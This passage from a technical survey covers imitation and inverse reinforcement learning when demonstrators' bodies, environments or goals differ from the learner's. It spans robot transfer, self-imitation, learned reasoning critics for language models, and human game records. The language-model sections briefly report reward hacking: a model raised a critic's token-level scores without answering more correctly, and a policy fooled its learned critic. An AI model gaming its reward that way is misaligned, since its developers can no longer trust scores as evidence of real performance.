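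In one example, there are two actions. One leads to a good place that earns 1 per step forever, and the other leads to a bad place that earns −1 per step. The demonstrator always chooses the good action, but it fails 10% of the time and leads to the bad place instead. The good action never fails for the learner. Maximum-entropy IRL trains the learner to visit each place as often as the demonstrator does, and the learner can do this only by choosing the bad action 10% of the time. With a discount factor of 0.9, this lowers its return from 9 to 7.2.

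In general, the loss is at most

γRd / (1 − γ)²,

where R is the largest absolute reward and d measures the mismatch. To compute d, take each action in each state, add up the absolute differences between the two environments' next-state probabilities, and use the largest total. In the example, d is 0.2 and the bound is 18. That is the entire gap between the best and worst possible returns, so the bound rules nothing out here. It does correctly show that the loss grows in proportion to the mismatch.

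To reduce the loss, Viano and colleagues add an opponent during training. On a fixed share of steps, the opponent takes control and makes the worst available move. The learner adjusts the reward until the two together visit each place as often as the demonstrator did, and then it acts alone. In the example, an opponent that controls 10% of steps causes every visit to the bad place, so the learner always chooses the good action and the loss disappears.

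The tests used five grid worlds in which 0 to 20% of the demonstrator's moves and 0 to 10% of the learner's led to a random square. The ordinary method did worse as the demonstrator's moves became less reliable, while the robust version stayed closer to a policy planned with the true reward. When the demonstrator's moves were reliable, the robust version was sometimes slightly worse because it was too cautious.

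The engineer has to estimate the size of the mismatch to set the opponent's strength. If the opponent is too weak, the original problem returns, and if it is too strong, performance drops a little. The main results use whichever of four strengths worked best, so they are somewhat optimistic.

An opponent is also a good model only for actions that fail more often for the demonstrator than for the learner. At the taxi driver's rebuilt junction, left and right have swapped destinations, so d is 2, its largest possible value. The paper's rule of thumb gives the opponent control d/2 of the time, so the opponent would always be in control.

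### Translating between bodies and viewpoints

When the learner's states differ from the demonstrator's, the learner needs to translate between them. It uses a state map f to convert its current state into the corresponding demonstrator state, looks up what the demonstrator would do there, and uses an action map g to convert that action into one of its own.

Kim and colleagues worked out when such maps exist. Roughly, it must be possible to merge states and actions in one setting so that good behaviour there follows the same dynamics as good behaviour in the other. A swinging pendulum and a pole balanced on a cart meet this condition, because the learner can ignore where the cart is. A robot can follow a person's movements if the task needs only the kinds of movement the robot can make, but no map exists if the task needs all of the person's joints and the robot has fewer.

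A single task may not be enough to find the right map. For example, if an arm reaches only straight ahead, a map that swaps left and right may fit the recordings perfectly, but it fails when the goal is to one side. Both Kim and colleagues and Raychaudhuri and colleagues therefore use several proxy tasks, each of which rules out more wrong maps. These are simple tasks, such as reaching for various points, that both the demonstrator and the learner's body have already performed.

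Many earlier methods needed paired recordings, in which the two bodies perform a task in sync. These are hard to obtain when one body is slower than the other. Neither of these newer methods needs paired recordings, and in Kim and colleagues' tests some recordings were twice as long as others.

Kim and colleagues' method, generative adversarial MDP alignment, has four steps:

1. For each proxy task, clone a policy from the demonstrator's recordings. Also fit a model that predicts the effects of the learner's actions.
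2. Adjust f and g so that the translated policy predicts the actions in the learner's own recordings.
3. At the same time, train a classifier to distinguish the demonstrator's real steps from the learner's translated ones, and adjust f and g to fool it. This pushes the maps to preserve the dynamics.
4. For a new task, clone the demonstrator's policy and translate it with the same f and g, without further practice.

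The experiments covered six combinations of mismatch and task. The demonstrator's arm had random noise in its dynamics, had an extra segment, or was seen from a different viewpoint. The new tasks were to reach 12 distant goals, push a block or trace letters. The translated demonstrations were about as useful as demonstrations on the learner's own arm, while most rival methods failed. A rival method that used no proxy tasks worked when the viewpoint changed by 30° but not by 180°.

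Another competing method did better than both the translation and the learner's own demonstrations, but it included practice in the target simulator. A perfect translation may therefore be unnecessary if such practice is easy to obtain.

Raychaudhuri and colleagues removed the need for the demonstrator's actions, which videos and many other recordings lack. Their method translates the recorded states instead of the policy. Translating a state and then translating it back must recover the original, and pairs of successive states must still look realistic after translation.

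These checks would still allow a map that matches the start of a task to its end. The method therefore also estimates how close each state is to the end of the task and requires the translated state to be equally close. After translating the new task's demonstrations, the learner tries random actions in its own environment to learn which action leads from one state to the next. It then fills in the demonstrations' missing actions and trains on them by behavioral cloning.

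The scores below are fractions of the demonstrator's performance, averaged over 10 runs. The last column shows the method without the check on how close each state is to the end.

| Demonstrator and learner | New task | Full method | Best of three rivals | Without the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm with doubled friction, normal arm | Reach new goals | 0.99 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Same arm, view turned by 180° | Reach new goals | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
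| Same arm, view turned by 180° | Trace a letter | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Three-segment arm, two-segment arm | Reach new goals | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Six-legged ant, four-legged ant | Reach new goals | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Four-legged ant, half-cheetah | Reach new goals | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.43 |

How different two bodies look poorly predicts how hard it is to transfer between them. Transfer from an ant to a half-cheetah worked better than transfer from six legs to four. The letter task provides little evidence about which method is best, since one rival performed nearly as well as the full method.

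Gui and Doshi's reward can also transfer between these two bodies, but it needs a new encoder for the half-cheetah's states. When that encoder was trained on a single half-cheetah demonstration, the half-cheetah reached 84% of its demonstrator's score using a reward inferred from injured ants.

### A few demonstrations on the right body

To use proxy tasks, someone must first get the learner's body to perform several tasks well. Someone who can do that may also be able to record the new task directly, as Chu, Ma and colleagues (2026) do in *Semi-Supervised Cross-Domain Imitation Learning*. Their learner trains without practising, using one labelled demonstration of the task on its own body and 60 or 101 unlabelled recordings, most of them random behaviour. It also uses 2,400 recordings from another body, about a third of them skilled.

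The method, AdaptDICE, first uses the source recordings to learn which situations are valuable and which steps are worth imitating. It then learns maps from the target's states and actions to the source's that make the values learned from the source consistent with what happens in the target recordings. Finally, it clones the target recordings, giving more weight to steps that look skilled. Each weight combines an estimate from the target data with one translated from the source.

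Chu and colleagues added body parts to three simulated robots and replaced one robot arm with another in three manipulation tasks. AdaptDICE beat all three rival methods on every task. Comparing it with a version that ignores the source data is more revealing. The last column shows results for the full method with four more labelled target demonstrations.

| Task and change of body | Target data only | With source data | With source data and five labelled demonstrations |
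|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, extra thigh | 2,534 | 2,290 | 2,578 |
| Ant, fifth leg | 3,922 | 3,673 | 4,494 |
| Half-cheetah, second back leg | −2 | 4,171 | 9,296 |
| Lifting a block, different arm | 12 | 39 | 65 |
| Opening a door, different arm | 58 | 140 | 162 |
| Wiping a table, different arm | 14 | 20 | 38 |

The 2,400 source recordings clearly helped on three tasks. The gain on wiping was small compared with the variation between runs, and the average fell slightly on the hopper and ant. The half-cheetah results also varied widely, with an average of 4,171 and a standard deviation of 2,659 over five runs.

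Four more labelled demonstrations on the right body raised the average score on every task and more than doubled it for the half-cheetah. This suggests that a few matched demonstrations can help more than many mismatched ones. But Chu and colleagues don't report results for five demonstrations without the source data, so we can't tell how much that data still contributed.

Their theorem guarantees that the blended estimate is no worse on average than the better of its two parts, if it is known which part is more accurate. In practice, the learner has to infer the target estimate's accuracy from how much it changed since the last round, and the source estimate's accuracy from its distance from the target estimate. A target estimate that has settled on a wrong answer would therefore look accurate. That may be one reason adding source data didn't help on the hopper and ant.

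### What each method needs

None of the methods in this table needs paired recordings.

| Method | From the demonstrator's side | From the learner's side | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial IRL (Fu and colleagues) | States and actions | No demonstrations | Source and target |
| Reward on compressed states (Gui and Doshi) | States from at least two sources | No demonstrations, or one if the body has different states | Source and target |
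| Robust IRL (Viano and colleagues) | States, and an estimate of the mismatch | No demonstrations | Target only |
| MDP alignment (Kim and colleagues) | States and actions, for proxy tasks and the new task | Proxy-task demonstrations with actions | None |
| Unpaired observations (Raychaudhuri and colleagues) | States, for proxy tasks and the new task | Proxy-task demonstrations, states only | Random actions in the target |
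| AdaptDICE (Chu and colleagues) | States and actions, skilled and unskilled | At least one labelled demonstration of the task, plus unlabelled recordings | None |

The reward-based methods need few or no examples of skilled behaviour from the learner's body, but they need a lot of practice. This is easy in a simulator, but a physical robot may fall over thousands of times before it learns to walk. The translation methods avoid most of that practice but need demonstrations on the learner's body. They are therefore most attractive when a robot can already do several simple things and has many new tasks to learn, because the engineer can reuse the maps for every new task.

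Apart from the itch-scratching test, the goal is the same on both sides in all these experiments, so they don't test a reward mismatch.

The maps could be wrong if the demonstrator and the robot have different goals in the proxy tasks. Suppose a person reaches for a cup slowly to avoid a spill, while the robot's own recordings show it reaching as fast as it can. The methods can't separate differences in goals from differences in bodies, so they may treat the difference in speed as physical. The resulting map could then turn other slow, careful movements into fast ones. These experiments can't measure how often this would happen with people, because they use programs trained on the same reward, which don't differ in this way.

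## Experiments in which demonstrations have no reward or a different one

Pshikhachev and colleagues called human demonstrations with a different reward or environment the most interesting case, and they introduced a method for handling one part of it, the missing rewards. Their method extends self-imitation learning, introduced by Oh and colleagues in 2018, in which a program remembers what it has tried and trains itself to repeat what worked. This helps when rewards are sparse, because a program that finds a reward once by luck can learn to find it again. But the program still needs that first success, which demonstrations can provide.

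### Self-imitation with and without recorded rewards

For each step in memory, let R be the discounted return that followed it and V(s) the program's current estimate of the return from that state. The clipped advantage is

A⁺(s, a) = max(R − V(s), 0).

Training adjusts the policy to minimise the average of −log π(a | s) × A⁺(s, a), with a small bonus for entropy, and adjusts V to minimise the average of A⁺(s, a)². If A⁺ were always 1, the policy would be trained by ordinary behavioural cloning. Instead, the program imitates a step in proportion to how much better it turned out than expected, and clipping makes it ignore steps that turned out worse.

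Pshikhachev and colleagues put the demonstrations in this memory at the start and keep them there. A demonstration that earned 65 gets a weight of 65 from a beginner that expects to earn nothing, and a weight of zero from a program that already expects 100. In their tests, demonstrations made up nearly all of the imitated steps at first and almost none once the program had outperformed the demonstrator. With methods that add a fixed incentive to imitate, someone has to schedule this decline by hand.

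The formula contains R, so each demonstration needs its rewards. For demonstrations without them, the workaround has three steps:

1. Clone the demonstrator.
2. Run the clone in the target environment and record the rewards it earns there.
3. Fill the memory with the clone's runs instead of the original demonstrations, then start self-imitation.

Self-imitation can work even when the clone rarely succeeds. The Chain test uses a 40 × 40 grid in which every move goes down one row, either left or right. Each move right carries a small penalty, but always moving right leads to a corner whose reward far exceeds the total penalty. Pshikhachev and colleagues mixed one demonstration of this route with up to 99 that only moved left. A clone of all 100 should go right on its first move about 1% of the time, and from there it has only the good demonstration to follow, so it should succeed about ten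 times in 1,000 runs. The clone's average score was close to zero, but self-imitation picked out the rare successes and solved the task consistently.

The other tests were Pommerman and four control tasks with sparse rewards. In Pommerman, players try to blow each other up with bombs. A win scores 1 and a loss −1, and the map changes every game.

| Task | Demonstrator | Clone | Self-imitation, no demonstrations | With recorded rewards | Reward-free variant |
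|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, running | 10.7 | 5.9 | 0.0 | 392.6 | 316.6 |
| Walker, running | 288.0 | 310.2 | 70.8 | 502.3 | 497.2 |
| Hopper, hopping | 0.4 | 4.3 | 0.0 | 36.3 | 21.4 |
| Swinging up a pole | 63.1 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 674.5 | 765.7 |
| Pommerman | 1.0 | −0.27 | −1.0 | 0.968 | 0.976 |

Without the recorded rewards, performance dropped slightly on three of the five tasks and more on the half-cheetah and hopper. In Pommerman, the clone won roughly a third of its games, which was enough for self-imitation to learn to win almost all of its own. The best rival method scored 0.80. Using the clone's network as the starting policy, instead of storing its episodes, was less reliable and failed in one of three Pommerman runs.

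The demonstrators were all programs, and they acted in the learner's own environment. A hand-written controller swung up the pole, a tree-search program that had won a Pommerman competition played that game, and programs trained by reinforcement learning controlled the three runners. The runners' goal differed slightly from the learner's, because they had learned to hold a speed just above the threshold for earning a reward, while the learner got more reward the faster it went. The experiments therefore tested missing rewards and a mild reward mismatch between programs, but not demonstrations from a person with a different goal or in a different environment.

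In principle, the workaround can handle both kinds of mismatch, since the clone acts under the learner's dynamics and earns the learner's rewards. But the clone must succeed at the learner's task at least occasionally. Pshikhachev and colleagues give the example of a robot that must stack three cubes but has a demonstration of stacking only two. If only a complete stack earns a reward, the demonstration scores zero and self-imitation ignores it, though it contains most of the skill required. They suggest a generalised version of the algorithm that also values steps leading to promising states. Human demonstrators with a different goal would often produce demonstrations like this, which contain useful steps but earn no reward on the learner's task.

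### Separating the environment from the demonstrator's goal

*PsiPhi-Learning* (Filos, Lyle and colleagues, 2021) addresses reward mismatch. Its learner shares an environment with several demonstrators whose goals are unknown, as a driverless car shares a road with other drivers. The learner receives their states and actions, labelled by demonstrator, but not their rewards.

The method describes each step by a list of features Φ(s, a), such as minutes spent and tolls paid. It assumes that everyone's reward is a weighted sum of the same features, Φ(s, a)·w, with weights w that differ from person to person. For each demonstrator, the method also estimates the successor features Ψ(s, a), the discounted total of each feature that the demonstrator will accumulate after taking action a in state s. These are Abbeel and Ng's feature expectations, calculated separately for every state and action.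 The learner can then calculate its own return from following a demonstrator as Ψ(s, a)·w, using its own weights for w.

The taxi driver prefers the free 26-minute ring road to the 20-minute tunnel with a $6 toll, while a second driver, whose employer pays the tolls, always takes the tunnel. Without discounting, their successor features at the station are (26 minutes, $0) and (20 minutes, $6). Passengers who care only about time have weights of −1 per minute and zero per dollar, so the two routes score −26 and −20, and the cab should copy the second driver. Calculating these scores doesn't require knowing why either driver chose their route.

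Nobody gives the learner the features, so it has to infer them too:

1. For each demonstrator, fit Ψ and w so that action probabilities proportional to exp(Ψ(s, a)·w) predict the recorded actions.
2. Recover the features of a single step as Φ(s, a) = Ψ(s, a) − γΨ(s′, a′), where s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and require the same Φ for all demonstrators.
3. Let the learner act, and find the weights under which Φ·w matches the rewards it receives.
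4. In each state, use those weights to evaluate every demonstrator's behaviour and the learner's own, and take the action with the highest estimated return.

The last step lets the learner copy one driver at one junction and another at the next. If the estimates are exact, its return is at most 2φ‖w − w′‖/(1 − γ) below the best possible, where φ is the largest size of the features and w′ denotes the weights of the demonstrator whose goal is closest to the learner's. A group of drivers with varied goals is therefore more useful than an equally large group that shares a goal far from the learner's. If the demonstrators are no help, the learner can still improve its own policy by ordinary reinforcement learning.

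Filos and colleagues tested this in a highway simulator with three kinds of traffic. When the other cars had the learner's goal, cloning and another imitation method, SQIL, learned fastest, and the new method was nearly as fast. When the other cars stood still and the learner had to accelerate into a particular lane, both imitation methods did very badly, while the new method did about as well as reinforcement learning without demonstrations. When the other cars had various preferred speeds, lanes and following distances, the new method clearly beat all the others, including reinforcement learning.

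They also tested transfer on a grid of coloured coins, using tasks that rewarded or penalised red and green coins in four combinations. After one episode of a new task, the new method had learned the new weights and earned the maximum score on all four, while SQIL needed 100 episodes. Before that first episode, the new method had scored −0.4 on the combination that penalised both colours, so it still had to learn the goal even though it already knew the features.

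The demonstrators followed scripts or had learned by reinforcement learning. The highway results come from three runs per method. The fitted model also assumes that each demonstrator picks better actions more often than worse ones, so it doesn't fit a driver who has misjudged the tunnel's length.

### Demonstrations of a similar task

Guo, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement learning with Demonstrations from Mismatched Task under Sparse Reward*, studied learning from a single demonstrator, which gives no range of goals to choose from. A robot arm had 40 demonstrations of inserting pegs into holes of one shape and had to learn to insert pegs into holes of other shapes, sometimes in slightly different places. It received a reward of 1 for a complete insertion and 0 otherwise. The demonstrator was a program trained with a more detailed reward.

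A common approach stores the demonstrations in the learner's memory with the rewards they earned. Guo and colleagues found that this works poorly when the task changes. In their peg-insertion task, the learner follows the demonstrations, fails to insert the peg and receives no reward. After enough failures, it estimates that the demonstrated path has no value and starts searching at random, even though the path ends within a few millimetres of the hole.

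Their remedy is potential shaping, which can add guidance without changing the best policy. They set the potential of each state to V(s), the demonstrator's estimated return from that state, so the shaped reward is r + γV(s′) − V(s). They also kept the learner close to the demonstrations by training V to be zero in states far from any demonstration and by giving the new task a higher discount factor than the one they used to calculate V.

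Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 for the demonstrations and 0.99 for the new task. A state ten steps before a successful insertion has V = 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.349, and the next state has V ≈ 0.387. Following the demonstration gives an immediate reward of 0.99 × 0.387 − 0.349 ≈ 0.035, even if the peg later fails to go in. Moving to a state with V = 0 instead gives a reward of −0.349. If the discount factors were equal, the reward for following the demonstration would be exactly zero. Guo and colleagues proved that following the demonstrator gives a positive immediate reward if the dynamics of the two tasks differ by less than a certain threshold.

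The method did best on all four new hole shapes in simulation. Cloning rarely succeeded, and adversarial imitation failed most of the time. When the holes also moved by an unknown amount, the method's lead over the common approach grew as the range of positions widened from 4 to 8 mm. With the original shape and the 4 mm range, the two were about equal. Guo and colleagues also ran the trained policies on a real arm, which succeeded in at least 23 of 25 attempts with each hole, but they compared the method with the others only in simulation.

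The reward mismatch here is small, because both tasks are to put the peg in the hole and only the hole's position differs. Guo and colleagues report that the demonstrations help less as the tasks become less alike. The demonstrations must also include enough reward information to calculate V, though for a successful insertion that is just a reward of 1 at the end.

In all three sets of experiments, irrelevant demonstrations did the most harm to methods that treat imitation as a goal in itself. In the highway task, learners trained by imitation alone copied stationary cars. In Chain, methods that combined the learner's reward with an incentive or constraint to imitate got worse as the share of bad demonstrations grew. The methods that continued to perform well either used the learner's own reward to decide what to imitate or added guidance that leaves the best policy unchanged. Bad demonstrations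 can still waste training time, and a wrong estimate of a demonstration's worth can mislead the learner.

### Language models without an answer checker

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In this decision problem, the state is the question and the text so far, and the action is the next token. The dynamics add that token to the text, so a model and an expert who answer the same question share an environment. The expert's answer is therefore a demonstration with no environment mismatch, and it usually has no reward.

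The standard way to learn from expert answers is supervised fine-tuning, which is behavioural cloning. For mathematics and code, developers often use reinforcement learning instead, with a program that checks each answer and supplies the reward. No such program exists for poems or research proposals, so several groups have tried to infer a reward from expert answers.

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, adapted adversarial IRL to worked solutions. A classifier, the critic, learns to tell good reasoning from bad, and its output becomes the reward. If the critic only had to separate the expert's text from the model's, it could rely on style. They therefore sort the training examples differently:

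- The good examples are the expert's solutions, plus any solution by the model that reaches the expert's final answer.
- The bad examples are the model's other solutions, plus copies of the expert's solutions with deliberate mistakes, such as a changed number.

The critic can score either the finished solution, every fifteenth token, or every token. The model writes eight solutions to each question, and training makes those with above-average scores more likely. The table gives the percentage of test questions the model answers correctly when the critic scores only finished solutions. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, MMLU-Pro contains difficult questions from many subjects, and MedReason contains medical exam questions.

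| Test and source of the demonstrations | Model | Supervised | Learned reward | True outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, people | Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 89.0 |
| | Llama3.1-8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 83.3 |
| | Qwen3-4B | 76.6 | 90.4 | 91.6 |
| MMLU-Pro, language models | Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 | 48.5 | 53.5 |
| | Llama3.1-8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 48.4 |
| | Qwen3-4B | 53.9 | 55.6 | 57.1 |
| MedReason, language models, with checks by doctors | Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4 | 67.1 | 69.2 |
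| | Llama3.1-8B | 79.5 | 77.6 | 82.8 |
| | Qwen3-4B | 67.4 | 68.9 | 71.8 |

The learned reward beat supervised training in seven of nine cases, but only the three gains on GSM8K are large. The other four gains are under two points, and each score has a margin of error of about two points. Llama3.1-8B did worse with the learned reward on the other two tests. GSM8K is the only test with human demonstrations, but it is also the only one devoted to arithmetic, so these results can't establish whether human authorship caused the larger gains.

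Scoring every token was less stable. With this method, Qwen2.5-7B scored 38.4% on GSM8K, far below its score with supervised training. The model learned to get higher scores from the critic without answering more questions correctly.

The method comes close to using an external checker, although Fanconi and colleagues describe it as needing none. When a question has a single right answer and the expert's answer is correct, testing whether the model agrees with the expert is the same as checking the model's answer. With a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy on GSM8K was 56% with this agreement test and 31% without it. Using the true outcome as the reward did better than the learned reward in all nine cases, so someone who has reliable final answers and only wants an accurate model should probably use those answers as the reward.

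However, the learned reward can also be used to choose among a model's solutions. When the critic picked one of 16, accuracy improved in 26 of 27 combinations of model, test and type of critic. The unstable model described above gained the most, 17 points, but still reached only 56%. A critic that scores individual steps can also find mistakes. When Fanconi and colleagues planted an error in a correct solution, the best critic's score dropped most sharply in the right place 86% of the time, compared with 56% by chance. *rePIRL* (2026) also uses IRL to learn a reward for the individual steps of a model's reasoning.

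### Expert answers without the expert's reasoning

Most published work, such as a poem in a magazine, contains the result and not the thinking behind it. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, therefore train a model to reason using only questions and final answers. Cloning is difficult in this setting because the probability of an answer is a sum over every line of reasoning that could have led to it, and there are too many to add up.

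They get round this with an argument much like the one behind maximum-entropy IRL. Suppose a model maximises a reward r(a, q) for answer a to question q, with a penalty β for drifting from its original behaviour. The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

π₀(a | q) × exp(r(a, q)/β),

where π₀ is the original model. To make the expert's answers as likely as possible, training raises the reward of the expert's answers and lowers the reward of the model's own. In the 2008 method, the same comparison took the form of observed feature counts minus expected ones.

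One language model acts as both the policy and the critic. The policy reasons and writes an answer. The critic then sees that answer next to the expert's, reasons about both, and either picks one as the expert's or declares a tie. In the mathematical tasks, the critic receives a reward of 1 for a correct choice and 0.55 for a tie, so it should choose only when its choice is more than 55% likely to be correct. The policy receives 1 if the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's and 0.6 for a tie.

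| Task and model size | Source of the answers | Before training | Supervised | Learned critic | True checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion parameters | GPT-5 | 2.0% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | An existing set of mathematics problems | 44.2% | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, 7 billion | Published poets | 1.2% | 5.9% | 25.0% | None |

In Countdown, the model must combine four numbers to make 24. The trained model tried combinations and, when one failed, tried another, although the demonstrations contained no examples of this. On DeepMath, a collection of harder mathematical problems, supervised training on the answers alone didn't help. Training with the learned critic did, but it scored nearly nine points lower than training with a true checker.

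The critic again has an advantage on the mathematical tests that it wouldn't have on open-ended work. If a problem has one right answer and the model finds it, the critic gets two equivalent answers and can safely label them a tie without being able to solve the problem.

The poetry experiment is closer to the intended use. The percentages are the share of comparisons in which GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to the published one, so they measure GPT-5's preferences, not human readers'. GPT-5 also wrote the prompts by working backwards from each published poem. The poets never saw these prompts and had their own goals, so the test includes an unmeasured reward mismatch. Both players' rewards and the quality of the poems fluctuated during training, despite an upward trend.

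The method is also sensitive to how the critic is set up. On DeepMath with the smallest model, accuracy fell from 41.3% to 35.9% when the critic had to answer without reasoning first, because it then output a tie every time. Accuracy fell to 35.4% when the critic trained only on recent answers, since the policy could return to earlier ways of fooling the critic that it no longer detected. Supervised training alone reached 35.7%. Each training step took 15 to 32% longer than with a true checker, and training needed more steps.

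*Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) trains a second model to write reasoning that leads from a question to its known answer, then trains the original model on that reasoning by supervised learning. This avoids having to keep training a policy and a critic against each other. The method recovered much of the performance on difficult questions that reinforcement learning had never solved, but training the second model requires a set of attempts already sorted into right and wrong.

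### A larger, separate judge

In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) remove the expert's answer from the critic's input. The critic is a separate language model that receives a question and one answer, and estimates the probability that the answer came from the expert set. That probability is the only reward, except that incorrectly formatted answers earn zero. To reward a correct product of two four-digit numbers, the critic has to recognise that it is correct without a reference answer.

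If the judge becomes perfect too quickly, it scores all of the model's answers near zero, and the model can't learn from those scores. Bou and colleagues therefore pause the judge's training when its accuracy gets too high. They expect the judge to rely first on differences in length or format and then, once the model has removed those, on differences in substance.

The results depended on the judge's size and the length of training. On multiplication, models trained with judges of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters were about as accurate as those trained with a true checker. On a harder task that required writing arithmetic expressions in code, models trained with a 32-billion-parameter judge overtook those trained with the checker after 4,000 steps. The results show that a judge can replace a checker on these tasks, but the models with a judge were trained for longer.

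This makes the gap in Cai and colleagues' DeepMath results look less like a fixed limit. Their critic was the same size as the policy, and it worked worse when it judged one answer at a time than when it compared two. But the papers use different tasks and models, so it isn't clear how much a larger critic would have helped on DeepMath.

Bou and colleagues also trained a model to write a research proposal's abstract from its title, using real abstracts of grants from the US National Institutes of Health as examples. The model's abstracts were harder to tell from real ones than those written by leading commercial models, both for scientists and for a panel of language models.

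That tests how closely the model's text resembles an expert's, which is also what the judge rewards. A scientist writing a grant abstract describes a project they have already planned, whereas the model has only the title and must invent the project. The judge can reward the abstract for sounding like a fundable proposal but can't check whether the research would work. Resembling an expert's text is a good goal only to the extent that the text shows what made it good.

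If a checker exists for part of the task, an engineer can use it to define the goal and use demonstrations for the rest. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) trains language models with both. Bou and colleagues describe the method as multiplying a judge's score by the checker's result, so a wrong answer gets no reward however expert it sounds, and a right answer gets more if it resembles the demonstrators' work.

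## Records of people driving, playing games and moving

In nearly all the experiments so far, the demonstrators were programs. Pshikhachev and colleagues made their claim about people and cited four works to support it. Ziebart and colleagues predicted the routes of Pittsburgh taxi drivers. Chentanez, Müller and colleagues (2018), in *Physics-based Motion Capture Imitation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated body to follow recorded movements. Scheller, Schraner and Vogel (2020), in *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning through Learning from Demonstrations in Minecraft*, trained a program to play Minecraft, a game of digging and building. Pearce and Zhu (2021), in *Counter-Strike Deathmatch with Large-Scale Behavioural Cloning*, trained one to play a shooting game.

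| Records | Who acted, and why | Reward in the record | Difference in environment | Support for the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh taxis | 25 cab drivers, trading off time, stress, fuel and other costs | None | None: the test trips are by the same drivers on the same roads | Partial: the reward is missing, but nothing is mismatched |
| Motion capture | People performing movements | None, but the learner can score its own closeness to the movement | A simulated body replaces a human one | Strong for environment mismatch, none for reward mismatch |
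| Minecraft | Volunteers doing set tasks for in-game money | Yes, with the time of each reward | Same game with simpler controls | Weak |
| Counter-Strike | Strangers on public servers and one strong player, mostly trying to score kills | None, but kills and deaths give one | Same game and main map, without sound or radar | Partial: some stray goals, and a separate test on new maps |

All four methods learn from people, and three use records without a logged reward. Only the motion-capture method has to handle a large difference between the demonstrators' environment and the learner's, and none of the four is designed to learn from people whose goal differs from the learner's. The citations support the importance of human records more strongly than the importance of records from a different task or environment.

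### Games that keep score

Scheller and colleagues used MineRL, a public dataset with more than 500 hours of play. Guss, Houghton and colleagues (*MineRL*, 2019) collected it from volunteers on a public server. On the set tasks, they paid players in-game money in proportion to the reward earned, so players had a reason to pursue the same goal as the learner. They also stored the time of each reward. *The MineRL 2019 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (2019) describes the data as states, actions and rewards, so a method that needs recorded rewards could have used these demonstrations directly.

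The learner had to mine a diamond within 15 minutes, starting with nothing. It received a reward for each tool or material it obtained along the way, and these rewards grew roughly exponentially. Scheller and colleagues first trained a model to imitate the players, then trained it further by reinforcement learning for 8 million frames, the competition's limit.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
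| Cloning only | 16.2 |
| Cloning, then standard reinforcement learning | 2.9 |
| The same, with stored experience and a separate network to estimate returns | 15.7 |
| The same, ignoring steps that turned out worse than expected | 27.1 |
| The same, with a penalty for forgetting earlier behaviour as well | 39.9 |
| Human players | 1,004 |

Standard reinforcement learning undid much of what the clone had learned by imitating people. The clone reached the early steps often and the later ones rarely, so most of the training was on early steps. This training overwrote the skills needed for the later steps, which had the largest rewards. A learner can therefore lose the benefit of its demonstrations during practice even when there is no mismatch in the reward. Ignoring steps that turn out worse than expected is the same idea as the clipped advantage in self-imitation learning.

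MineRL's recordings of Minecraft's Survival mode are a better example of a reward mismatch, because players choose their own goals and nobody knows their reward function. Guss and colleagues paid these players only for time spent, to avoid imposing a goal on them. They suggested using the recordings to infer the players' rewards or to help train programs for the set tasks. Scheller and colleagues trained only on the diamond task and two closely related ones, chopping trees and making an iron pickaxe, and judged the other recordings unsuitable.

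Pearce and Zhu had no ready-made dataset, so they joined public Counter-Strike games as spectators and ran a script that followed the best-scoring player. This gave them 95 hours of screen images and game data. Spectators can't see which keys a player presses, so they wrote rules to infer the actions. For example, a drop in ammunition means the player fired. Movement keys were harder to infer because players also slow down when they bump into something or pick up a heavy weapon.

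They also recorded a little over three hours of play by a player ranked in the top 10%. They logged every key press and limited the player to the actions available to the learner. They trained the learner by behavioral cloning on the scraped recordings, then on these clean ones. The table gives kills per minute.

| Player | Against medium-difficulty bots | Against people |
|---|---|---|
| Clone of scraped recordings | 2.23 | 0.68 |
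| Clone of scraped, then clean recordings | 3.72 | 1.43 |
| Casual human gamer | 3.51 | 1.64 |
| Strong human player | 7.80 | 4.27 |

Pearce and Zhu easily reconstructed the missing reward by giving 1 point for each kill and subtracting 0.5 for each death and 0.02 for each shot. They used this reward only for an extra prediction task during training and did not train the learner to maximise it.

The players' goals differed somewhat from scoring kills, and a clone trained only on the scraped recordings sometimes shot at chickens. Pearce and Zhu wanted an opponent that plays like a person, so this behavior suited them, but it would be a fault in a program built to win.

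Adding recordings could also make the clone worse. Training on the 28% of the scraped data in which players held one particular assault rifle worked better than training on all of it. Pearce and Zhu attribute this to differences in playing style. Players with sniper rifles, for instance, move less and aim differently.

Pearce and Zhu estimate that a learner without the scraped recordings would need about 20 hours of clean ones to match a learner that had the scraped recordings and 2 clean hours. By that estimate, the 95 scraped hours replaced about 18 clean hours, or roughly five scraped hours for each clean one. They extrapolated from runs with no more than three clean hours, and both kinds of recording came from the same game and mostly the same map. If the two kinds differed more, it would probably take more scraped hours to replace each clean one.

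Pearce and Zhu also tested the finished clone on three maps it had never seen. It scored between 0.19 and 0.46 kills per minute, far below its 3.72 against medium bots on the familiar map. Ten minutes of clean recordings from each new map raised this to between 0.71 and 1.04. A learner that started from scratch on the original map needed about two hours of clean recordings to reach 1 kill per minute. The old recordings therefore worked poorly on their own, but they greatly reduced the number of matched recordings needed.

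### Movements recorded from another body

Motion capture records the positions of a person's joints over time, but not the forces that moved them. Those forces would be wrong anyway for a simulated body with different weights and joints. Chentanez and colleagues use reinforcement learning to find actions that make the simulated body follow the target movement closely.

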